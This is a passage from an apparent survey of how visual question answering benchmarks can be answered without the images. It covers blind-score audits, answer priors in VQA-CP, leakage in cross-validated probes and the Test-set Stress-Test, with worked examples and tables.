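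Across the full set, "yes" is correct for 48.0% of the questions and "no" for 52.0%, but the form of a question shows which source it came from. Questions from the third source ask whether a sentence from a report describes the X-ray, and the answer is usually "no" because 576 of the 696 sentences contain a deliberate error. Another 100 questions ask whether a normal X-ray shows any acute abnormality, so their answer is always "no". By the counts that Lotfinia and colleagues give, a rule that answers "yes" whenever a question names a finding and "no" to these other two kinds would get 1,778 questions right, or 69.8%. Gemma 4 scored 68.8% with the images.

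Lotfinia and colleagues assembled the set mainly to test whether answers change when the X-ray changes, and this rule does not affect that test. The rule would matter if someone used the overall accuracy to rank models.

### Construction fields and writing style

Designers often record how they made each example, including its source, template and intended scenario. If they make examples with different labels in different ways, these records can predict the label. *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in its own benchmark of 3,000 excerpts from support conversations. The task is to judge whether an assistant's reply moves the user in a harmful, neutral or productive direction. A harmful reply may sound kind while agreeing with a user's belief that they are worthless.

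A classifier that received only construction records, such as the source dataset, the support strategy and the template family, achieved a macro-F1 of 0.9946 on this benchmark. Macro-F1 averages the scores for each label so that common labels do not dominate. Each label's score combines the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always answers "harmful" would score about 0.22 on this benchmark.

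Models that judge the dialogues normally receive only the text, not these records. But the text was nearly as informative. A classifier that counted words and word pairs scored between 0.92 and 0.94, and one that used only features such as length and punctuation scored between 0.62 and 0.66. Han and colleagues' best system, which tracks changes in the user's emotions and beliefs, scored 0.9353. That score alone doesn't show that tracking those changes helped, because counting words did about as well.

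They then built a second benchmark that pairs each of 500 user contexts with a harmful, a neutral and a productive reply. The three kinds of reply have the same average length and number of sentences, and each source contributes equal numbers of each kind. On the simpler task of separating harmful replies from the rest, the construction records no longer helped. They scored 0.4000, the same as always answering "not harmful" when a third of the replies are harmful. Word counts scored 0.50, and the system designed for the task scored 0.65. The change of task makes the old and new scores hard to compare, but the system's lead over word counts is much better evidence for the system than its earlier score of 0.9353.

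### Questions written by a language model

Language models now write many test questions, and they can leave artifacts at a much larger scale than crowd workers. To build the chest X-ray benchmark *ReXVQA*, Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o turn radiology reports into lists of findings and then write four-option questions from those lists, without seeing the X-rays. Radiologists reviewed samples for clinical quality, factual accuracy and agreement with the image, and the team found only one mismatch among 200 questions. The checks the paper describes do not include trying to answer the questions without the X-ray.

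Asadi and colleagues tried this with the text-only model that beat every frontier model they compared it with. They trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 100,000 of the roughly 573,000 public training questions, using a single small machine. Because the model never received an X-ray, all its accuracy came from the wording of the questions and options and from its medical knowledge.

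They did not identify which cues the model used. One possibility they suggest is that language models leave implicit biases in the data they write, so a true option may differ in style from three invented ones. Some findings are also much more common than others. More than a third of the questions are about the absence of a finding, and a model could answer many of these by knowing which findings are rare.

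The radiologists in this comparison may have been trainees. Pal and colleagues' human baseline comes from three radiology residents, doctors still in specialist training, who scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3% on 200 cases, an average of 70.9%. If Asadi and colleagues used this baseline, a lead of more than 10% over that average puts the text-only model above even the best resident, but doesn't show how it compares with experienced radiologists.

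Answer options from real examinations can also leak information. In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026), which uses Polish medical examination questions, models beat chance when given the answer choices without the question or image.

### Statistical and knowledge-based shortcuts

A model can answer a question without the image in two ways. A statistical shortcut uses a pattern in the benchmark's questions and answers, such as the many low counts in VSI-Bench. A knowledge-based shortcut uses facts that the model learned from other text, such as the usual height of a refrigerator. A model can pick up statistical shortcuts when it sees similar questions with their answers, but it may already have the knowledge for the other kind before it sees any of the benchmark.

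Brown and colleagues separate the two by testing LLaVA-OneVision models of different sizes with and without visual input. Larger language models generally contain more knowledge, so a blind score (the score without visual input) that rises with size suggests a knowledge-based shortcut. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions from many subjects, a larger language model raised the score substantially, but adding the images made little difference. On VSI-Bench, size barely affected the blind score, and adding the video helped a lot. On CV-Bench, both helped, but visual input helped more than size.

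VSI-Bench resists knowledge-based shortcuts but is still open to statistical ones. LLaVA-Video's blind score on it rose by 18.8 points after training on similar questions. MMMU shows the reverse pattern. GPT-4o answers 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, but a smaller text-only model gained little from training on the benchmark's own questions.

Model size is an imperfect measure of knowledge, because a larger model may also be better at eliminating implausible options or may have memorized more leaked test questions. The two kinds of shortcut can overlap. With the books and bookcases in CV-Bench, for example, a model could already know how rooms usually look or could learn the pattern from the questions.

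### Should real-world knowledge count as a flaw?

Under Brown and colleagues' definition of a shortcut, real-world knowledge counts as a flaw whenever it makes the image unnecessary. If "lamp" is usually the right answer when a question asks which of two objects is closer to a desk, a model can often answer correctly without the image, whether the pattern exists because people put lamps on desks or because of how the designers sampled scenes.

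Poliak and colleagues write that using background knowledge about the world in language inference "may be justifiable as an aspect of natural language understanding", although it is not in the spirit of the task. They are more critical of models that learn irregularities peculiar to a dataset. Gururangan and colleagues warn against discarding every easy question, because some test real knowledge. For example, a model must know that dogs are animals to infer from a caption about a dog that there is an animal. They suggest balancing words like "animal" across the labels instead.

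The two answers are compatible if the benchmark states what its score should measure. Knowing the usual height of a refrigerator is useful, and a robot with a poor camera should probably use it. But a score that rewards this knowledge does not measure how well the robot judges height from an image. Similarly, a test of medical expertise can reasonably reward a model for knowing which diseases are common, as long as nobody takes the result as evidence that the model can interpret an X-ray.

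Designers can also score knowledge and perception separately. *OpenMedReason* (2026) grades a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. Replacing the images with blank ones lowered the scores for medical knowledge by 19–26% and those for perception and the rationale by 32–76%. The models could still recall general medical facts but had much more trouble connecting them to the case.

### How much accuracy survives without images?

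Blind scores usually combine all these sources. In *Mirage*, frontier models' accuracy without images averaged 70–80% of their accuracy with them. The averages for single benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks toward the top.

This ratio can be high even when a model learns nothing from the text. Suppose a test consists of yes/no questions, so that guessing scores 50%, and a model scores 70% with the images. If it guesses at random without them, it still keeps 50/70, or 71%, of its accuracy. Subtracting chance from both scores gives a better measure:

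share kept above chance = (blind score − chance) / (score with images − chance).

In the example, this gives zero. Asadi and colleagues do not report the corrected figure, but they give the numbers needed to estimate it for three models and three benchmarks. The next table assumes that chance is 20% on MicroVQA, a test on microscope images, and on MedXpertQA-MM, a test of medical expertise, because both have five answer options. It assumes 25% on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, because MMMU-Pro has four.

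| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
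| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

The correction lowers the average share of accuracy kept from 63% to 47%, which is still a lot for models that could not see the images. The correction would matter even more for VQA-RAD, the radiology benchmark of yes/no questions.

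The table also conflicts with one of Asadi and colleagues' stronger claims, that in every combination of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the additional accuracy from providing them. For Gemini 3 Pro, images added 36.7 points to a blind score of 32.1% on MicroVQA and 39.9 points to a blind score of 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM. The blind scores in the table come from the run that the team used for its filtering method, B-Clean, so the claim may rest on a different run.

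Some of the surviving accuracy may come from contamination. Asadi and colleagues found that telling Gemini 3 Pro the name of the benchmark raised its accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which suggests that it had learned something specific to these datasets. Earlier filtering also offers limited protection. MMMU-Pro excludes questions that text-only models could answer, yet all three models in the table score well above chance on it without images.

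*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) supports the finding that medical benchmarks are especially vulnerable. Replacing the image with a different one lowered scores by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks but by 48 to 61 points on general ones. The small drop on medical benchmarks could mean that the questions reveal their answers, but it would also occur if the models read medical images poorly and gained little from the correct ones.

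### A benchmark with a low blind score

*Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a test of intuitive visual reasoning, shows that a high blind score is avoidable. Only 4 of its 522 tasks were solved in all three blind attempts. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model compared, scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them, so it kept about 12% of its accuracy.

Several of the benchmark's design choices probably contributed. Models write their own answers, so there are no options to compare. People wrote each question without a template, and each task has its own image or video, so a model can't carry an answer over from another question about the same scene. The process took a lot of work, as only 522 of 3,466 proposed tasks passed three rounds of review.

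A few questions still contain clues, such as one about the physical process that created "the muddy channel that the rescue workers are clearing". Without the image, the model answered that it was a flash flood or mudflow and invented uprooted trees as evidence. This first attempt passed, but at least one of the other two failed.

The 6.6% blind score on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* is not directly comparable with the blind scores in *Mirage*. Its free-form answers leave less room for lucky guesses, and its blind test included an instruction not to guess if the model lacked information. *Mirage* gave no such instruction, and without it the 6.6% might have been higher.

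## Why can a shifted training split not reveal a flawed test set?

A large drop on VQA-CP is evidence that training went wrong, but it doesn't show whether the test questions are sound. The drop is the difference in how well a model's learned habits work on two sets of questions. A test set can be flawed even if no model has learned to use the flaw, and a cue that works equally well on both sets causes no drop.

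### What the drop measures

Suppose a rule f uses only a cue z, such as the first words of a question or the lengths of the answer options, and gives the answer f(z). On a test set D, its accuracy is

A_D(f) = P_D(f(z) = a),

the share of questions in D for which the rule gives the correct answer a. If I is an in-distribution test and S is a shifted one, then

drop(f) = A_I(f) − A_S(f).

If each combination of cue and answer is equally common in I and S, the two terms are equal, so the drop is zero for every rule that uses z, even one that gets every question right.

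A test set D has an exploitable artifact if at least one such rule does better on it than guessing:

max_f A_D(f) > chance.

This condition depends only on D. Training affects which rule a model learns, but not which rules would work on the test.

The drop in score shows whether a shortcut learned in training stops working when designers change the link between one cue and the answer. It can't show whether a different shortcut would work on both tests, because a split that changes only one link can reveal only the shortcuts that depend on that link.

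### An example with 1,000 questions

Two hypothetical tests each have 1,000 two-option questions. The option that was usually correct in training is correct for 800 questions in the in-distribution test and 200 in the shifted test. The longer option is correct for 700 questions in both.

| Rule | In-distribution test | Shifted test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the usual training answer | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
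| Choose the longer option | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| Guess at random | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Avoid the usual training answer | 20% | 80% | −60 points |

Choosing the longer option and guessing at random both give a drop of zero, although only the first exploits a flaw in the test. The last row shows that the shifted test also has a strong answer prior, which now favors the opposite answer. To remove that prior, the designers would have to make the usual training answer correct for 500 questions instead of 200.

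The length cue can also inflate the score of a model that does use the images. Suppose a model can read the answer from the image for 40% of the questions and chooses the longer option for the rest. If length is equally informative for both kinds of question, the model scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 82%, on both tests. It would score 70% if it guessed randomly instead of using length, so the cue adds 12 points without causing a drop between the two tests.

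A training method could appear to fix a model by moving it from one shortcut to another. If a model stopped following the training prior and started choosing the longer option, its score on the shifted test would rise from 20% to 70% and its drop would shrink from 60 points to zero, even though it would be no better at using images.

### Cues that the drop misses

Some cues keep working because the new split doesn't change them, though few cues in VQA-CP are completely unaffected. The split puts all questions with a given type and answer in either the training set or the test set, so it also breaks more specific rules within a question type. According to *Discovering the Unknown Knowns* (2021), the most common answer to "What color is the banana?" is "yellow" in VQA-CP's training set and "green" in its test set.

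A cue can survive the shift if it points to the same answer across question types. A model might learn from "What sport is" questions that a racket in the picture means "tennis", then use this cue on a differently worded test question with the same answer. The procedure for making VQA-CP may help such cues survive, because it is meant to ensure that the words in the test answers also occur in training.

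Links between objects and answers are common. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* grouped a random sample of VQA v2 questions by the object in the image most strongly associated with the answer. The answers were unevenly distributed in 79 of the 81 groups, compared with 52 of 65 when the questions were grouped by type. Choosing the most strongly associated object makes some unevenness likely, but the result suggests that question type is far from the only useful cue. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* points out that if a method made a model less reliant on these other cues, VQA-CP would not show the improvement.

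Other cues occur only in the test set. Brown and colleagues list several ways this can happen, including chance, when a limited number of questions are selected, and filtering by people. For example, reviewers might remove ambiguous questions from a test but not from the training data, and the correct options in the remaining questions might tend to be longer than the incorrect ones. Training on the unfiltered questions would not teach a model to choose long options, so the artifact would not affect its score on either test.

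However, a model that had learned the length rule elsewhere would benefit. If the longer option were correct for 500 questions in the in-distribution test and 700 in the shifted one, a model following this rule would score 20 points higher on the shifted test. If a model used several cues, this gain could hide part of a loss caused by another shortcut.

The split can also create new cues. Suppose the answers to 100 questions of one type are "white" for 30, "black" for 25, "red" for 20, "brown" for 15 and "green" for 10. The best single guess, "white", is correct for 30% of them. If the split puts the "black" and "brown" questions in the test set and the rest in training, "black" is correct for 25 of the 40 test questions (62.5%) and "white" is correct for 30 of the 60 training questions (50%).

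When a question type occurs on both sides of the split, moving whole groups makes the answers easier to guess overall. If m₁ and m₂ are the most common answers on the two sides, guessing each on its own side gets a share p(m₁) + p(m₂) of the original questions right. One of these must be the most common answer in the original pool, so the total is always higher than the share a single guess for the whole pool would get right.

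VQA-CP's test set should therefore have strong answer priors of its own, which a probe trained on some of its questions and scored on the rest should detect. This is an inference from how Agrawal and colleagues made the split, not a measurement, but it fits the finding that inverted guessing scores 83% on the yes/no questions. These priors do not help a model trained only on the VQA-CP training set with no information about the test, but they could help one that has been given similar test questions with their answers.

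### What VQA-CP does repair

VQA-CP does make the test less exploitable, since always giving the most common training answer for the question type works much less well there than on VQA v2. Results by answer type from Agrawal and colleagues show where this change has the most effect.

| Answers | Most common training answer, VQA v2 | Same rule, VQA-CP v2 | Question-only network, VQA v2 | Same network design, VQA-CP v2 |
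|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 64.4% | 19.4% | 68.0% | 35.1% |
| Number | 27.0% | 11.7% | 31.0% | 11.6% |
| Other | 8.8% | 2.4% | 27.2% | 7.1% |

With the split, models no longer gain from giving the answer that was most common for a question type in the VQA-CP training set. Much of what a question-only network learns from the rest of the wording also stops helping. Giving the most common answer never worked well on the "other" questions, so the split had little to correct there.

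But the repair depends on the training set. The test answers are still predictable from the question type, and a model trained on different data may not have learned the priors that VQA-CP penalizes.

### Why a clean test set does not vouch for the training

The reverse inference fails too. A test set without artifacts does not show that training taught a model to rely on the right features.

In a hypothetical third test of 1,000 questions, the usual training answer is correct exactly half the time, and so is the longer option. Two models can each read the answer from the image for half of the questions. For the rest, one model gives the usual training answer and the other guesses at random.

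| Test | Image, then training prior | Image, then random guess |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution (prior correct for 80%) | 90% | 75% |
| Clean (prior correct for 50%) | 75% | 75% |
| Shifted (prior correct for 20%) | 60% | 75% |

The figures are based on the assumption that the prior works equally well whether or not the model can read the image. The clean test correctly measures how much each model gets from the images, but only the shifted test can show that one of them has learned a shortcut. This is why VQA-CP remains useful for studying training.

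Brown and colleagues removed 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions about videos, choosing mainly those that were easy to answer from typical sizes, counts and other answer statistics. They then compared LLaVA-Video-7B before and after fine-tuning on questions that still had the old patterns. On the reduced test, fine-tuning raised the score with video from 31.3% to 48.7% and the blind score from 20.3% to 32.0%. Removing test questions had no effect on what the model learned from its training data. The reduced test was cleaner, but the blind gain shows that it still had patterns the model could use without the video.

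### When models come pretrained

VQA-CP was designed for models that learn to answer questions from its own training set. Many current models can answer questions without that training, and most benchmarks for them contain only test questions, as Brown and colleagues note. Without a training set, designers can't compare how often each answer appears with a cue in training and in the test, so they can't deliberately reverse the relationship.

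Researchers can still run a pretrained model on the VQA-CP test set, but the score then measures something different. *FRAMES-VQA* (Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues, 2025) tested PaliGemma-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that takes images and text, on this set both without further training and after fine-tuning on the ordinary VQA v2 training set. The last column shows the model's accuracy on VQA-CE, the set of VQA v2 questions on which common patterns give wrong answers.

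| PaliGemma-3B | VQA v2 validation | VQA-CP v2 test | VQA-CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 54.4% | 54.3% | 30.7% |
| Output layer fine-tuned | 78.2% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 86.3% | 86.2% | 71.7% |

Each of the existing models that Agrawal and colleagues tested dropped by more than 20 points on VQA-CP. But across all seven versions of PaliGemma that Huang and colleagues tested, the scores on VQA v2 and VQA-CP never differed by more than half a point. This doesn't show that PaliGemma is free of shortcuts, because it had not trained on the VQA-CP training set and so had not learned the particular priors that the test contradicts.

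The priors in VQA v2 probably help on some VQA-CP test questions and hurt on others. For a given question type, following the prior works better than it did on VQA v2 if the most common VQA v2 answer was placed in the VQA-CP test set, and fails if that answer was placed in the training set. These effects can largely cancel out.

Another problem with the fine-tuned scores is that many of VQA-CP's test questions must also have been in the fine-tuning data, because the test set comes from the VQA v2 training and validation sets combined. If the split drew evenly from both, about two thirds of the test questions were in the fine-tuning data. But this overlap can't explain why the scores were just as close without fine-tuning.

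VQA-CE still shows a gap of 14.6 points after standard fine-tuning. Harder questions may explain some of this gap, but the contrast with VQA-CP suggests that models can look robust on VQA-CP while making more mistakes on questions where other patterns mislead them.

Some researchers still use VQA-CP with older pretrained models. *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) combines LXMERT with a bias-reduction method and reports 71.3% on VQA-CP v2, compared with 46.2% for LXMERT alone in earlier tests. The higher score may partly reflect better use of the images, but it does not show whether the test questions have other artifacts.

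### Images that contradict common facts

Test designers can also study pretrained models with unusual images. They do not need a training set, because they can choose a fact that almost every model has learned, such as the number of legs on a chicken, and show the model a picture in which that fact is false.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) did this with altered animals, logos, flags, chess pieces and game boards, along with optical illusions and patterned grids. The five models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, scored 100% on questions about the unmodified subjects. They averaged 17.05% on the altered images and the other counting and illusion questions, and 75.70% of their answers matched the expected wrong answer, usually a familiar fact. On animals with an extra leg, they scored 2.1%.

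The models' vision components seemed to contain the information needed to count the legs, since a simple classifier that Vo and colleagues trained on the output of such components reached 95.26% accuracy. This is strong evidence of a training failure, although not all the tasks were easy. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

Removing the backgrounds from the images raised accuracy by 21.1 points, to 38.1%, and cut the share of answers that matched the expected wrong answer by 40.6 points, to 35.1%. About half of that reduction therefore went to other wrong counts, so weakening the shortcut was not enough to produce correct counting.

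The same benchmark also shows that a test can expose a training failure and still have an evaluation failure. The leg-counting images show 68 five-legged mammals and 23 three-legged birds, and the question refers only to "this animal". A model that always answered "5" would get 75% of the questions right without seeing the images. A model that recognized the animal and added one to its usual number of legs would get them all right without counting. The five models had clearly not learned either rule, and showing them examples of altered animals in the prompt did not help.

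Vo and colleagues also asked yes/no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The correct answer is "No" for every altered image, so a model that always said "No" would score 100% on them. The models averaged 25.1% because they usually said "Yes". Also testing the original images guards against a model that always says "No", since "Yes" is always correct there. If a model had to get both versions right to earn credit, neither a fixed answer nor the rule of adding one would work.

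The benchmark's optical illusions are split evenly between originals and versions modified so that the correct answer reverses. The models averaged 50.9% overall, which looks like random guessing. But they scored only 23.7% on the modified versions, and therefore about 78% on the originals, because they mostly gave the textbook answer to both.

CounterCount, the more recent set of paired images, is less predictable because its edits both add and remove parts. Alzahrani and colleagues found that models gave the usual count for about two thirds of the images with missing parts, but for only 22–36% of those with added parts. Replacing a name such as "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference. The cue that prompts the usual count must therefore be mostly in the picture, so a test that withholds the image can't detect it. Using only the altered images leaves a small artifact,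 because the usual count is never correct for them. When it is one of four options, ruling it out raises the chance of a lucky guess from 25% to 33%.

*Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger artifact in its own benchmark, VIA-Bench, which has 1,004 multiple-choice questions about visual illusions and anomalies, such as a hand with six fingers. The best of more than 20 models, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 69.2%, and people scored 93.3%. Hou and colleagues tried to keep the wording from giving away the answers by shuffling the options and randomly reversing some of the two-option questions. They then gave the questions to GPT-4 Turbo without the images.

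| Category | GPT-4 Turbo without images | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Motion illusions | 88.0% | 32.7% |
| Geometric and spatial illusions | 61.1% | 29.6% |
| Gestalt illusions | 35.0% | 23.1% |
| Color illusions | 25.9% | 28.4% |
| General visual illusions | 24.8% | 32.6% |
| Visual anomalies | 2.9% | 28.5% |
| Average | 39.6% | 29.1% |

The motion questions are easy to answer without the images because nothing in a still picture can move. The very low score on anomalies could mean that the model gave the normal answer, such as five fingers, or that it chose "Not sure", which is an option for every question and never the correct answer. A model that learned to avoid that option would guess correctly more often. Most of this doesn't show in the average because the high and low scores partly cancel out.

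Models that receive the images can use the motion shortcut too. Asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B to think step by step raised its accuracy on motion illusions from 79.0% to 93.7%. Hou and colleagues examined its reasoning and attributed the improvement to the assumption that images are static, not to better analysis of the pictures.

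## How can designers find the artifacts in their own test set?

The simplest audit is a blind test, like the one Hou and colleagues ran on VIA-Bench. A score well above guessing proves that the model can answer some of the questions without the visual input. A low score is harder to interpret, because it also depends on luck, the prompt and the model's prior knowledge.

Some correct blind answers are lucky guesses. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* ran a blind control that removed the images and videos but kept the prompt and grading the same. One question asks whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered no, claiming that the director was too far away. It also correctly guessed on which side of a man a puck had passed, a question it got wrong on all three attempts when given the visual input. Repeating the test filters out some of these guesses,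 because a model that picks randomly between two answers has only a one-in-eight chance of being right three times in a row.

The prompt can also make a model's score understate its ability. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse in 23 of the 30 MMMU-Pro subjects when they told it that the image was missing than when they simply left the image out. The instruction helped in 5 subjects and made no difference in 2. They suggest that a model that answers as if there were an image uses patterns that it doesn't use when told there is none. They did not establish the mechanism, but designers can run both prompts and take the higher score.

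Neither prompt lets the model learn the test's own regularities, and training a model on them can reveal shortcuts that prompting misses. In the HellaSwag benchmark, a model picks the most plausible ending for a short text. Models that saw only the endings could reach up to 70%, so other researchers selected a cleaner subset, GoldenSwag, on which such models did worse. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, then trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right ending from the endings alone. It reached 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, so the subset that had seemed cleaner was easier to exploit after training.

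### How the Test-set Stress-Test works

Brown and colleagues propose the Test-set Stress-Test (TsT), which measures what a model could learn to answer without the image. It uses cross-validation, a standard method that repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and scores it on the rest.

1. Divide the test questions into five parts, called folds.
2. Take a text-only language model (Qwen2-7B in the current version of the paper) and tune it on the questions, answer options and correct answers in four of the folds.
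3. Score the tuned model on the fifth fold.
4. Start again from the untuned model with a different fold held out, until every fold has had its turn.

Every question x then has a bias score, s(x), from a model that was not tuned on x. In the first version of the paper, s(x) was the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A high s(x) means that the other test questions, together with what the model learned before tuning, are enough to predict the answer to x.

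The score for the whole benchmark is the accuracy across all five held-out folds. Brown and colleagues compare it with the same model's accuracy before tuning:

gain = held-out accuracy after tuning − accuracy before tuning.

Knowledge the model already had and could use raises both terms, so the gain mostly reflects what the model learned from the test questions. Some of what it learned may be harmless, such as the expected answer format.

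The tuned model answers only questions it hasn't seen, so memorizing answers doesn't help. A pattern helps only if it carries over from some questions to others.

### Why the probe trains on test questions

Training on the test set normally ruins an evaluation because the score no longer measures how a model handles new questions. TsT avoids this problem because designers use the tuned models only to audit the questions, not to report ability, and can discard the models afterward.

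Separate training data is often unavailable. Where it exists, it may lack artifacts that are specific to the test set, so a probe trained on it would miss those artifacts and might learn patterns that the test set doesn't share.

Separate data is still useful for measuring how much an ordinary developer could gain by training on similar material. On VSI-Bench the two approaches roughly agree. The TsT probe scored 43.0%, and LLaVA-Video-7B's blind score was 44.7% after its extra training.

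### Results on four benchmarks

The next table shows the gains in the paper's first version and in its current version (October 2026). VideoMME is a set of multiple-choice questions about videos.

| Benchmark | Questions made from templates? | Gain, current version | Gain, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | Yes | 17.9 points | 31.4 points |
| CV-Bench | Yes | 13.1 points | 33.3 points |
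| VideoMME | No | 4.1 points | 6.4 points |
| MMMU | No | −0.7 points | 8.6 points |

The probe learned much more from the two benchmarks built from templates. On VSI-Bench, tuning raised its score by 17.9 points, from about 25% to 43.0%. Always giving the most frequent answer to each kind of question scores 34.0%, so answer frequencies alone could account for about half the gain. The other nine points must come from finer patterns, such as the typical sizes of particular objects.

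*Beyond 3D VQAs* (2026) supports the VSI-Bench result with a different method. The researchers put the dataset's averages in the prompt, such as the average room size of 20.5 square meters, instead of training a model on the questions. They concluded that these averages are enough to solve a significant portion of the benchmark.

Training the probe on MMMU produced almost no gain, yet GPT-4o scored 52.3% on the benchmark without the images. A gain near zero therefore does not mean that a benchmark requires vision, because a 7-billion-parameter probe cannot show how well a larger model can answer from the text alone. Designers need both a trained probe and a plain blind test with the strongest model available.

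A model's blind score before tuning can't replace the gain from tuning, as a control with MMStar shows. MMStar's designers tried to keep only questions that need the image. The untuned model's blind score was about the same on MMStar as on the comparison questions, but tuning raised it by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the comparison questions.

Chandak and colleagues found similar weaknesses with a more restricted probe, which received the answer options but not the question. They trained it on the benchmark's training set if there was one. Otherwise, they trained it on a random half of the test set and scored it on the other half.

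| Benchmark | Random guessing | Options only, after training |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro, ten options | 10% | 51% |

MMLU-Pro, like MMLU, tests knowledge across many subjects, but it has ten options per question instead of four. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options. They lowered the chance of a lucky guess but made the correct option easier to pick out, probably because they differ in style from the original options. Before training, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, so testing it without training would have revealed less than half of the excess over guessing.

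A model can sometimes find the answer without the question by working out from the options what the question must be. It is then answering more or less as intended, so its success is not necessarily a sign of a flaw. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for checking multiple-choice tests, tries to separate these cases from shortcuts. It gives three strong language models only the options and asks them to answer and then guess the question. It reports a shortcut only if the models choose the right option and the guessed question does not match the real one. This makes the flags more specific, but it relies on the models' own account of how they reached the answer, which may be inaccurate.

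### Finding the cue with a random forest

A tuned language model can show that a test is predictable, but not much about why. Brown and colleagues therefore built a second version of TsT around a random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Designers first turn each question into a list of features that don't require the image, such as the question's length, its type and the objects it mentions. They then run the forest through the same five-fold procedure, which takes minutes on an ordinary processor.

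A forest also gives each feature an importance, which measures how much that feature contributed to sorting the training examples. The importances add up to 1. For the VSI-Bench questions about an object's longest dimension, the average size of that type of object in the training folds had an importance of 0.968, so the forest relied almost entirely on typical sizes.

This pointed directly to the questions at fault. Some objects in the benchmark hardly vary in size:

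| Object | Average size | Standard deviation | Deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | 90.4 cm | 3.4 cm | 4% |
| Washer | 87.1 cm | 5.0 cm | 6% |
| Bed | 216.1 cm | 17.2 cm | 8% |
| Radiator | 146.3 cm | 110.4 cm | 76% |
| Ceiling light | 71.8 cm | 55.8 cm | 78% |

Questions about dishwashers had the highest bias scores, while questions about radiators and ceiling lights had low scores. A designer can drop the dishwasher questions or look for scenes with unusual dishwashers, though these may be hard to find because dishwashers come in standard sizes.

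A feature with low importance can still provide a shortcut. The object's name had an importance of only 0.009, even though it completely determines the average size. When two features carry the same information, a forest may rely on one and leave the other looking irrelevant. Removing the average size from the feature list would not have removed the shortcut, because the forest could still have used the name.

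The forest can also detect only the artifacts that its features describe. When questions follow templates, a short program can extract the objects, directions and distances from every question. MMMU questions follow no fixed form, so Brown and colleagues consider this kind of feature extraction infeasible and recommend the language model.

### How the figures changed between versions

The first version of the paper used Qwen2.5-7B as the probe. Its untuned score on VSI-Bench was 25.0%, almost the same as the current probe's, but tuning raised it to 56.4%, compared with 43.0% for the current probe. The change of model may account for some of this difference. The first version also took a gain of 8.6 points on MMMU as evidence of learnable patterns, a conclusion that the revision changed.

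In the first version, the random forest scored 75.5% on CV-Bench, slightly above the tuned language model's 73.4%, and Brown and colleagues credited the careful design of the features. The revision excludes features whose value depends on the held-out answer that the forest has to predict, and the forest's score fell to 56.1%.

Such a leak is easy to miss. Suppose a question asks whether a lamp or a chair is closer to the camera. In the training folds, "lamp" was correct in 60% of the questions that offered it and "chair" in 40%. The forest can legitimately use both numbers, because anyone who reads the options could look them up. But if one feature contains the percentage for the correct option, a value of 40% means the answer must be "chair". The forest can learn this even if the percentages themselves are useless for predicting answers.

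Taking all the statistics from the training folds would not prevent the leak in this example, because the leak is in the choice of which statistic to look up. Designers can test for it by shuffling the correct answers among the questions and rerunning the whole audit, including the calculation of the features. Shuffling removes any real pattern, so a sound probe should do no better than guessing, while a leaking one would still score well.

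The leak may not explain the whole 19.4-point drop. CV-Bench is still predictable from its text, since the corrected 56.1% is well above the 43.1% that the first version reports for always choosing the most common answer.

### Questions that share a scene

Some patterns in VSI-Bench are specific to particular videos, so randomly splitting the questions into folds can raise the probe's score by putting questions about the same scene in different folds. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a scene in the same fold, the score fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

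A model that has seen other test questions about the same scenes could exploit all the patterns behind the higher figure. The lower figure is a better estimate for a model trained on other scenes, and it is still about 14 points above the untuned score and 5 points above the score from guessing the most frequent answers. A designer who publishes only the higher figure overstates how far the patterns generalize.

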